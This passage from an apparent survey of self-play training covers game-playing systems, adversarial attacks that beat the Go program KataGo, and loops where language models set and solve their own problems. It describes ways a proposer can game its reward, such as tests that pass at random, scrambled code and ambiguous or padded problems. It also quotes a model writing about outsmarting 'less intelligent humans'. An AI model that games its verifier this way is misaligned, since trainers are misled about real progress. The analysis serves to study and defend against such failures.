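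Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, using 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and 64 more to train the network. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), the chess run took about nine hours and 44 million games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours. In 100-game matches, the finished versions beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. In Go, AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

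### Beating the last version without improving

In a *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The *exploitability* of a strategy $\sigma$ is how much a best-responding opponent can win against it beyond the value of the game:

$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma)=\max_{\sigma'}u(\sigma',\sigma)-v^*.$$

Here $u(\sigma',\sigma)$ is the opponent's average payoff from playing $\sigma'$, and $v^*$ is that payoff when both sides play perfectly. On average, no opponent can beat a strategy with zero exploitability.

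In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, so $v^*=0$. Suppose the first player always chooses rock, and each new player is the best response to the one before.

| Round | New player | Average payoff against predecessor | Exploitability of new player | Exploitability of the average of all players so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
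| 3 | Scissors | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Rock | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 100 | Rock | 1 | 1 | 1/100 |

Self-play can produce a cycle in which every player always beats its predecessor, yet the hundredth player is the same as the first. AlphaGo Zero replaced its best network only when a new one won 55% of games against it, and every player in such a cycle would pass that test. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the latest network.

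The average of the players does improve. Choosing one of the 100 players at random to play each game comes close to the unbeatable mix, which uses each move one third of the time.

This depends on the game's symmetry. Suppose rock now wins two points from scissors, and every other win is still worth one. The best responses follow the same cycle, so their average still approaches one third of each move. But an opponent who always plays rock gains an average of $2\times\tfrac13-\tfrac13=\tfrac13$ point per game against that mix. The unbeatable mix is now one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors.

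*Fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, fixes this by training each new player against the average of all earlier players instead of only the latest. Julia Robinson proved that year that this average approaches an unbeatable strategy in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. Neural networks can only approximate the procedure, because training rarely finds an exact best response and averaging the parameters of several networks doesn't average their behavior.

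### Which games cycle

David Balduzzi and colleagues showed in 2019 that the payoffs in a symmetric zero-sum game can be split into a *transitive* part, which ratings explain, and a *cyclic* part, which they can't. In the uneven version of rock-paper-scissors, if each move's rating is its average payoff against all three moves, rock gets ⅓, paper 0 and scissors −⅓. These ratings predict that rock beats paper by ⅓, but rock loses by 1, which leaves −4/3 unexplained. Subtracting the predicted payoff from the actual one for every pair leaves ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with each win worth 4/3. Beating the previous version is good evidence of progress only when the transitive part dominates.

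Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that many real games are shaped like a spinning top if height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling at that skill level, with most of the cycling at middling levels. They tested this on nine games and argue that it explains why training often needs a population of players. A sufficiently varied population can cover the wide middle, while a single player may keep cycling there. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

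Hidden information makes cycling harder to avoid. Chess has a best move in every position, but a poker player who always bluffs, or never does, is easy to beat. Good poker therefore requires mixing actions in the right proportions, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### Opponent pools, leagues and damped updates

The simplest remedy is to train against saved older versions as well as the current one. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this approach and explains that training only against the current version can cause overfitting. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones.

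A pool contains only the strategies that training happened to produce. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced, extends the pool deliberately:

1. Start with one policy, for example one that moves at random.
2. Play the policies in the pool against each other and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Use the table to choose a mixture of policies, such as the mixture that is unbeatable within the pool.
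4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from that mixture.
5. Add the new policy to the pool and repeat. If it can't beat the mixture, training has found no remaining weakness.

In either version of rock-paper-scissors, a pool that starts with rock adds paper and then scissors. The table then gives the mix that no policy can beat. Choosing only the latest policy in step 3 gives the cycle of best responses, while weighting all policies equally gives fictitious play. The method takes considerable computation because each new policy requires its own training run, and a pool of 100 has 4,950 pairs to compare.

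To build AlphaStar (2019), which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, DeepMind trained a league of 12 networks at the same time. Three were the *main agents*, one for each of the game's factions, and the rest were *exploiters* trained to find weaknesses.

| Role | Number | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | Current main agents in about a third of games, otherwise mostly saved players from the whole league |
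| Main exploiters | 3 | The current main agents, or earlier versions when those are too strong |
| League exploiters | 6 | Saved players from the whole league |

When an exploiter had beaten its targets often enough or run out of time, the league saved a copy as a permanent opponent. Main exploiters then restarted from a model trained on human games, and league exploiters sometimes did too. Exploiters didn't have to be good all-round players, because a strategy that beat only the current main agent still exposed a flaw. Main agents played more of their games against saved opponents they often lost to. With a weight of $(1-w)^2$, where $w$ is the agent's win rate against each opponent, opponents it beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time receive about 1%, 28% and 71% of the games. AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked human players.

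Another approach changes the learning dynamics so that a single network converges. Players that adjust their strategies gradually tend to circle the unbeatable mix, much as the two networks circle the solution in the simple GAN example. Penalizing them for moving away from a fixed reference strategy makes them spiral inward. In the uneven rock-paper-scissors game, if the reference plays each move equally often and the penalty has strength $\eta$, play converges to a mix in which each move's probability is proportional to $e^{u/\eta}$, where $u$ is the move's average payoff. At $\eta=1$ this mix is 37% rock, 39% paper and 24% scissors, with an exploitability of 0.13. At $\eta=0.1$ exploitability falls to about 0.03, but the weaker penalty damps the circling less.

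DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) used this approach for Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the types of their opponent's pieces. It trained toward the resting point, made the resulting strategy the new reference, and repeated the process.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, instead weaken the penalty and shrink the updates together as training proceeds. Their Stratego program, Ataraxos, remained underdeveloped when they weakened the penalty too slowly. When they weakened it too quickly, the program improved fast but became nearly deterministic (entropy collapse), after which it learned little more and was often easy to exploit.

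With a suitable schedule, Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash cost at least $3 million. DeepNash won 42 of 50 rated online games in 2022, but its opponents were well below the top level. It lost 9 of 28 games at the 2023 world championship.

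Ataraxos also shows that search needs to stay close to the network's own choices. The network alone scored 2095 on a rating scale. Search raised the score to 2218 with a penalty for moving away from those choices, but lowered it to 1733 without the penalty, because it exploited quirks of the simulated opponent that real opponents didn't share.

Some games need neither a league nor a pool. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used plain policy-gradient self-play to train an agent for a strategy game with hidden information. Training took a week on four GPUs, and the agent beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. In a conference version of the work, Straka and Schmid list population-based self-play among the techniques they dropped. A builder can therefore start with plain self-play and add opponents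 if tests reveal cycling or an exploitable weakness.

### Adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs

If cycles were rare at high skill, a superhuman Go program should have few exploitable weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learned by AlphaZero-style self-play. They trained an adversary from random parameters against progressively stronger frozen versions of KataGo, using only the adversary's moves as training data. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

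The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. If colors are assigned at random, two perfect players would each win half their games on average, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring before KataGo detects the threat. The adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

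The adversary is otherwise a poor player. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, so the game has a cycle that includes a player far above human level. Human experts have learned to use the attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defenses. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small share of self-play games from positions containing such rings. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the May 2023 version beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games even without search. The second defense alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary, for nine rounds. The third replaced the convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a transformer.

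New adversaries beat all three. The table's result for the December 2023 version at the higher search setting comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI.

| Program | Defense | Search simulations per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Practice from ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Practice from ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
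| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo variant | Nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| New Go program | Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The variant trained for nine rounds learned to stop the attacks it had seen, beating earlier adversaries more than 95% of the time with moderate search. But a new adversary trained with less than 5% as much compute won 81% of games against it at 512 simulations per move, although only 4% at 4,096. Most of the successful attacks still used rings, with differences that a human would consider minor. A new kind of attack against the December 2023 version led KataGo to give away two stones and won 91% of games at 512 simulations.

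A later network that combines convolutional and transformer layers looks more promising. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report that it reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 24% on 24 games recorded from the original adversary. But this test was easier than facing a newly trained adversary. The defenses above also worked against known attacks and failed only against newly trained ones.

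Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the program to misjudge rings. When both players misjudge rings in the same way, neither has a reason to attack one, so the training games rarely expose the mistake. Tesauro had warned of this problem in games without dice. The evidence is indirect, because Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolutional networks as the sole cause but didn't train a Go program with a league or PSRO.

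KataGo's rising rating during self-play was accurate for the opponents it met but did not reveal the weakness. To look for such weaknesses, a developer can freeze the model and train an adversary against it. The adversary's winnings give a lower bound on exploitability, but a failed attack proves little, because a longer or different search might succeed. Finding attacks also takes a lot of compute. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defender.

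### Language models that learn from games

Self-play can also train a language model on games in the hope that it will reason better on other tasks. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used tic-tac-toe, a simple card game called Kuhn poker, and a negotiation game. One model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move. It received a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and was trained with a policy gradient.

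Each role needs its own baseline, which is the average reward for that role and is subtracted from the reward for each game. Because the game is zero-sum and the same model plays both sides, a shared baseline would always be zero, even if one role were much easier to win. Suppose the player who moves first in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4. With separate baselines of 0.4 and −0.4, a win worth 1 counts as 0.6 for the player who moves first and 1.4 for the player who moves second. Without separate baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

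With the baselines, average scores on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose for all five models, although the training included no problems from those subjects. As a control, Liu and colleagues trained the same models to copy 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before training | After copying games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
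| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score to 43.4, so most of its gain didn't require a variety of games. The model came to use expected-value calculations and case-by-case analysis more often in its play, and it also used them in its mathematics answers.

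The gains were much smaller for the last two models, which had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason. Self-play may therefore partly bring out abilities that ordinary post-training also brings out. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model did worse than random moves at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, which suggests that some of its early progress came from learning to give usable answers. An instruction-tuned model that hadn't trained on these games won 57.6% of its matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash across six games, close to the self-play model's 59.5%.

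In further controls, training against random opponents failed, and training against a fixed language model produced smaller gains on the reasoning tests. The model's win rate against its fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, rose from 0% to 62.5%, while the self-play model won between 50% and 53% of games against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues interpret the steady rate as a sign of continued learning, but a model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against a recent copy, so the reasoning scores are better evidence. All these controls use the same games, so they don't show whether games are better practice than the same amount of reinforcement learning on ordinary problems.

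## Having a model set its own problems

Self-play on a game gives a model unlimited practice, but only at that game. In a proposer–solver loop, the model writes problems as well as solving them, so it can practice any task whose answers can be checked. But no rules determine whether a problem is worth solving, and the designs differ mainly in how they address this.

### The procedure and its origin

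A typical round has six steps:

1. The proposer writes a batch of problems, often after seeing a few earlier ones.
2. A validity check discards problems that are malformed or have no usable answer.
3. The solver attempts each remaining problem several times, often eight or ten.
4. The verifier marks the attempts, which gives each problem a pass rate.
5. The solver earns a reward for each correct attempt, and the proposer earns one for problems whose pass rate falls in a desired range.
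6. The trainer updates both roles, which may be two separate models or one model with two prompts.

Some trainers update the proposer and solver in alternating blocks. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) trains the proposer for 5 steps and then the solver for 10, because a single update hardly changes what the solver can do. The solver's reward falls sharply whenever a new batch of harder questions arrives, so a sawtooth reward curve is normal here.

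The loop goes back to Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, who trained agents in mazes and control tasks. The proposer, which they called Alice, acts for $t_A$ steps and then stops. The solver, Bob, has to undo the result or reproduce it from the starting position, which takes $t_B$ steps. With a scaling factor $\gamma$, the rewards are

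$$R_B=-\gamma t_B,\qquad R_A=\gamma\max(0,\;t_B-t_A).$$

Suppose an episode lasts at most 30 steps, $\gamma$ is 1, and a solver that fails uses up all the remaining time. If the solver fails a 5-step task, it uses the remaining 25 steps, and the proposer earns $25-5=20$. If it fails a 10-step task, the proposer earns only $20-10=10$. The proposer therefore does best with the simplest task that the solver can't yet do. Once the solver can do the 5-step task in 5 steps, that task earns the proposer nothing.

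The proposer and solver partly compete and partly cooperate. The proposer is rewarded when the solver struggles but penalized for making tasks needlessly long. It also has to carry out each task itself, which rules out impossible tasks when the solver's job is to repeat them.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in a small, predictable environment, the game can reach equilibrium only when the solver knows the fastest route between any two states. If the solver were slow on some route, the proposer could earn a reward by setting that route as a problem. Loops for language models have no such guarantee, because a proposer can usually write a problem without being able to solve it, so they need another way to check that a problem has an answer.

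### Absolute Zero: problems that Python can check

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Python executor for this check. One language model plays both roles, and every problem involves a program, an input and the resulting output.

| Kind of problem | The solver sees | The solver must supply | The answer is correct if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | The output | It equals the output Python computed |
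| Abduction | Program and output | An input | Running the program on it gives that output |
| Induction | Some input–output pairs and a short description | A program | It gives the right outputs for pairs the solver didn't see |

For example, the proposer might write a program that sorts a list and returns the second number, with the input [4, 1, 3]. Python runs the program and returns 3, so the correct answer comes from Python and not from the model. In the deduction problem, the solver has to predict the 3. In the abduction problem, it can give any list whose second-smallest number is 3, such as [3, 0, 9].

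A proposed program has to run without errors, avoid packages that could damage the system, and return the same output twice. If $s$ is the solver's pass rate, a valid problem earns the proposer

$$r(s)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1,\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The loop starts from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Each prompt to the proposer contains several earlier problems and an instruction to write a different one. The trainer keeps a separate reward baseline for each of the six combinations of role and problem type, for much the same reason SPIRAL needed one for each player.

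Zhao and colleagues averaged the results on three coding benchmarks and on six mathematics benchmarks, and then averaged the two figures.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 |

Among the coding models, larger ones gained more. The 7-billion-parameter coding model outscored the best comparison model of its size, which scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 curated problems. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points and its coding score by 5.0, although it practiced only on code.

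Part of this gain probably comes from abilities that ordinary post-training would also bring out. Qwen's instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.7, almost the same as the plain model after Absolute Zero training. The same doubt applies to the results with games.

The executor checks answers but not the reasoning behind them. The Llama model once wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues concluded that such loops still need human oversight.

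### R-Zero: problems without an outside answer key

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes the executor. Its proposer writes mathematics questions in ordinary language, and the solver's most common answer serves as the answer key. The proposer and solver are separate copies of the same base model.

To score a question, the trainer samples ten answers from the solver and finds the share $\hat p$ that agree with the most common one. The proposer's reward is

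$$r=\max\!\left(0,\;1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|-\frac{|C|}{B}\right).$$

The first part peaks when half of the answers agree. The last term penalizes repetition, where $|C|$ is the number of similarly worded questions in the batch and $B$ is the batch size. If half of the answers agree but a quarter of the batch has nearly the same wording, the reward is 0.75.

The updated proposer then writes 8,000 questions. The trainer keeps those for which 3 to 7 of the solver's 10 answers agree. It rewards the solver for matching the most common answer, with no outside check that this answer is correct.

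Even so, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose for all four models. Huang and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero on the same models.

| Starting model | Before | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 46.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 52.7 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 36.6 | 38.5 |

R-Zero trains on mathematics and Absolute Zero trains on code, which favors R-Zero in this comparison. On three broader reasoning benchmarks, R-Zero scored higher with two of the models, about the same with one and lower with the other. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on human-labeled mathematics problems gave an average of 50.6, and R-Zero came close to that without any human-written problems. Training with R-Zero first and then on the labeled problems worked better than training on the labeled problems alone.

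The gains didn't last. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after 15 solver steps. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked after 45 and then dropped. Over the same period, its answer keys became less accurate.

| Solver steps | Mathematics score | Keys correct, judged by Gemini | Keys correct, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 48.1 | 71% | 79% |
| 30 | 48.4 | 56% | 69% |
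| 45 | 49.1 | 49% | 63% |
| 60 | 46.5 | 42% | Not reported |

(The paper gives slightly different scores for step 45 in different places, from 49.1 to 49.9.) Both judges found that accuracy fell steeply, but the exact accuracy is uncertain because they marked different samples of questions and their own answers may be wrong.

A fixed solver did worse on later questions than on earlier ones, which suggests that the proposer was making them harder. Harder questions make the solver's majority answer, which serves as the answer key, less reliable. But wrong keys don't fully explain why the models eventually got worse. The smallest model began to get worse when about 71% of its keys were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when about 49% of its keys were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that the loop also loses variety or amplifies its own biases, as in model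 collapse.

Using one model for both roles gave worse results. The model's score peaked at 47.3 after 15 steps, and by step 45 only 33% of its answer keys were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero also uses one model, but it gets the keys by running Python code, so the model's overconfidence can't corrupt them.

### The arithmetic of difficulty

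Both rewards favor problems of intermediate difficulty because their designers expect a solver to learn little from problems it always or never solves. Under GRPO, which R-Zero uses, a group of eight attempts produces an update only if some are right and some are wrong. With a true pass rate of $p$, the chance of this is

$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8.$$

Absolute Zero's reward seems to favor the lowest possible pass rate above zero. But the trainer sees only a few attempts, and if all of them fail, the proposer gets nothing. Averaging over the possible outcomes of eight attempts gives an expected reward of

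$$(1-p)-(1-p)^8.$$

| True pass rate | Chance that eight attempts differ | Proposer's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.07 |
| 5% | 34% | 0.29 |
| 26% | 91% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 57% | 0.10 |
| 99% | 8% | 0.01 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives a best pass rate for the proposer of $1-8^{-1/7}$, or about 26%. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, analyze a rescaled version of this reward and put the optimum at around 20%. With 64 attempts instead of 8, the best pass rate would fall to about 6%, so increasing the number of attempts also pushes the proposer toward harder problems.

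R-Zero aims for 50% instead. Huang and colleagues justify this with a theoretical lower bound on how much the solver can still learn. The bound is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest at one half. With GRPO, choosing 26% or 50% makes little difference to the number of wasted groups, since more than nine in ten groups produce an update either way.

### What the pass rate misses

A problem can have an ideal pass rate and still teach the solver nothing useful. Wei and colleagues describe several ways for a proposer to earn the highest possible reward with such problems.

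The proposer's crudest trick is to write a test that passes at random about a quarter of the time, whatever the solver does. Running the test twice on the same program would expose this, but the proposer could compute the "random" result from the program's text, so that it varies between programs but never between runs of the same one. If the proposer can't change the tests, it can break a function and scramble the surrounding code until the solver can't understand it.

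A proposer could also keep setting one narrow kind of problem and change only its difficulty. It could make the numbers in a multiplication longer as the solver improves, or join several problems and require the solver to get all of them right. Four problems with a pass rate of 70% each have a combined pass rate of about 24% if success on one doesn't affect the others. Every problem would be valid and have a correct answer key, but the solver would practice very little of what the trainer wants it to learn.

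When the answer key comes from a majority vote, a problem can also be ambiguous or have the wrong answer as its key. "How many months have 30 days?" could mean exactly 30, which gives 4, or at least 30, which gives 11. If the solver's answers split evenly between the two, the question gets R-Zero's full reward before the repetition penalty, and chance decides the key. If the solver makes the same mistake in six answers out of ten, the question passes the difficulty filter and the mistake becomes the key.

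The pass rate also doesn't show which skill a problem requires. *SearchMaster* (2026) points out that a search agent may fail a question that needed only a shallow lookup. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes a similar objection to using R-Zero's reward to teach image-tool use, because a confusing question may not require a tool.

In chess, playing better always means winning more, so longer training against a strong opponent is useful. But a stronger proposer may only become better at finding worthless problems. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend basing problems on large amounts of varied real material and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions.

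### Planting and repairing bugs

They applied this advice to software. They argue that someone with only a Python interpreter could learn everything about Python, but not the knowledge contained in real programs. Their loop, Self-play SWE-RL, therefore uses real code repositories. The model receives a repository with its dependencies installed, but no bug reports or instructions for running the tests.

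As the proposer, the model explores the repository, works out how to run its tests, and plants a bug. It also removes or weakens some of the tests that would reveal the bug. An automatic check then runs the code to confirm that:

- the selected tests pass on the original code;
- enough of them fail once the bug is in place;
- weakening the tests hides at least some of the failures;
- every changed file contributes to the bug, so that restoring any one of them makes at least one failing test pass.

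As the solver, the model receives the broken code and a code change describing the removed tests. It earns 1 if its repair passes all the tests and −1 otherwise. Before marking a repair, the verifier restores the original test files, so the solver gains nothing by editing them. The trainer also deletes the repository's history because it might contain the correct code. Failed repairs become new bugs for the solver to fix, which adds more natural mistakes to the training data.

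The proposer earns −1 for an invalid bug and −0.8 for one that the solver always or never fixes. Otherwise it earns $1-1.8s$, where $s$ is the fraction of the solver's attempts that succeed. When the prompt simply asked for bugs, the proposer mostly made trivial one-line changes. Asking it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing those bugs with ones made by undoing past changes worked best.

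Wei and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model for 150 steps. Its success rate rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Both benchmarks consist of real software problems described in ordinary language, though none of the training problems were described that way. Throughout training, the model did better than one trained on the same repositories with human-written bug reports and tests.

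This is one of the larger experiments on such loops that a leading AI company has published. It used 512 GPUs, and the researchers presented it at a major machine-learning conference in 2026. However, the experiment used a research model and doesn't show whether Meta uses the method for its main products. Chen and colleagues warn that outsiders know about self-improvement work inside the leading laboratories only from what those laboratories publish.

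### Searching for answers

For questions about the world, the anchor can be a collection of documents. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer an answer, such as a person's name. The proposer searches for facts and writes a question that leads to that answer. The solver then has to find the answer with its own searches.

The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's pass rate, so it could earn a high reward by writing questions that don't lead to the given answer. To prevent this, the solver first tries to answer each question without searching, using the documents the proposer found. The question enters training only if the solver succeeds.

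The proposer can still exploit the check. If it has found five biographies, it can ask, "Who is the earliest-born individual?" The question has a clear answer among those five people but not on the open web. Lu and colleagues therefore add unrelated documents, which the proposer can't see, to the ones used in the check.

| Check on each question | Simple questions | Questions needing several steps |
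|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Proposer's documents only | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| With 4 unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| With 7 unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

These scores are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose average over seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 41.5 to 49.5 with the best version of the check. The corresponding base model rose from 22.3 to 48.7, and the 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model from 55.1 to 58.5. Search-R1, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning on search tasks, rose only from 53.9 to 55.7. As with Absolute Zero, much of the base model's gain probably comes from learning to use its tools and give usable answers.

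Lu and colleagues describe the method as needing no supervision, but the answers come from public training sets. *SearchMaster* criticizes this reliance on preset answers for limiting what the proposer can explore. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses no human-written questions or answers and relies only on the search environment.

*Agent0* extends the idea to other tools, with two agents that start from the same base model and improve together on multi-step tasks. Access to tools doesn't automatically ensure correct answers, though. A calculator gives correct results, but something still has to check whether the agent calculated the right thing.

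### Corrupting a correct solution

A proposer can also make an existing problem harder. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) start with questions that have known answers and that the model already solves reliably. They cut off one of its correct solutions partway through and have the same model write a misleading continuation. As the solver, the model then has to continue from that text and still reach the right answer.

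The two roles here are fully opposed, since one earns 1 when the final answer is wrong and the other earns 1 when it is right. This is safe because the question doesn't change, so it remains solvable and the known answer still applies.

At first, the model almost never recovers, and it learns nothing from groups in which every attempt fails. Li and colleagues therefore show the model the original passage next to the corrupted one and have it write a short correction. They then train it to produce that correction when it sees only the corrupted passage.

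The training uses the model's own corrections in preference to those of a stronger model. The benefit of copying a correction is estimated to be proportional to the probability the model already gives it, and the model gave GPT-5's corrections a lower probability than its own. Across four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the training made the models better at finding errors and recovering from them. It often improved accuracy on uncorrupted problems too.

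### Whether the proposer needs training

Training the proposer takes more compute and gives it more opportunity to exploit its reward. Several of these projects tested leaving out this training, and their results were quite different.

| Loop and model | Proposer in the comparison run | Score without training the proposer | Score with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base | Frozen | 45.0 | 49.9 |
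| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B-Base | Frozen | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| Search Self-play, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Frozen | 44.2 | 49.5 |
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | The current solver with a different prompt | 45.4 | 46.8 |

A likely reason is that the "untrained" proposer in Absolute Zero still changed, because it shared its parameters with the solver. A frozen proposer keeps drawing from the same range of problems. When Search Self-play froze the proposer, the solver's training reward levelled off near 0.9, and its scores on two benchmarks rose at first but later fell. When it trained both roles, the reward rose and then dipped slightly as the questions became harder, but benchmark scores kept improving.

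The software experiments fit this explanation. Training only on bugs saved from earlier runs worked less well than generating new ones. But when Wei and colleagues rewarded the proposer only for valid bugs and ignored the pass rate, the results were almost as good. They suspect that the pass rate is too noisy for the proposer to learn much from it. Even when the true pass rate is 50%, eight attempts give exactly four successes only 27% of the time.

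If there is a reliable outside answer key, a builder can start with a single model that both sets and solves problems, and reward it for setting valid ones. A difficulty reward can be added later if it helps, but it may be better to work on keeping the problems varied first. In Absolute Zero, the average score fell by 3.0 points when the proposer was no longer shown its earlier problems, about twice as much as when the proposer was not trained.

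## Keeping self-made problems useful over long runs

A proposer can keep writing valid problems of the right difficulty long after those problems stop helping the solver. When Bailey and colleagues rewarded their theorem-writing proposer only for difficulty, its problems degenerated after about 4 million model outputs, so a shorter experiment could have missed the failure.

### Why a difficulty reward leads to drift

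Many different problems have the same pass rate, and training favors whichever kind is easiest for the proposer to produce. Adding and adjusting clutter is easier than inventing a lemma that needs a new proof idea.

Suppose the solver proves a statement 80% of the time, and the proposer joins that statement to three false ones with "or". The combined theorem is still true, because one true part is enough, but the solver has to find that part. If it picks a part at random, its pass rate falls to 20%. With a reward of 1 minus the pass rate, the proposer's reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8, although the only mathematics in the problem is the statement the solver could already prove. When the solver gets better at finding the true part, the proposer can add more false ones.

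### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey and colleagues judge a loop by its *target problems*, a fixed set from outside the loop that the training is meant to solve. They used 3,323 theorems, mostly translated by machine from school, competition and undergraduate mathematics into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, shows these targets to the proposer and adds a third role, the *guide*, which scores the proposer's problems.

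All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs. The guide stays frozen, while the proposer and solver train separately. Each round has five steps:

1. For every target that the solver has not yet solved, the proposer reads the target and writes one related theorem. The prompt asks for something simpler to prove that would help to prove the target.
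2. The solver attempts every target and every new problem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The guide compares each new problem with its target and scores it.
4. The trainer makes the solver's correct proofs more likely, using only problems with a pass rate of 50% or less.
5. The trainer updates the proposer, using the guide's score multiplied by a difficulty reward.

The guide rates three things: relevance to the target ($r$, from 0 to 5), complexity of the conclusion ($c$, from 0 to 4) and whether the theorem has redundant premises ($d$, 0 or 1). Its score is

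$$R_{\text{guide}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } c\ge 3,\\ r+(2-c)+(1-d) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The difficulty reward is $1-s$, where $s$ is the solver's pass rate on the problem, but it is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the pass rate is among the highest 30% in the batch.

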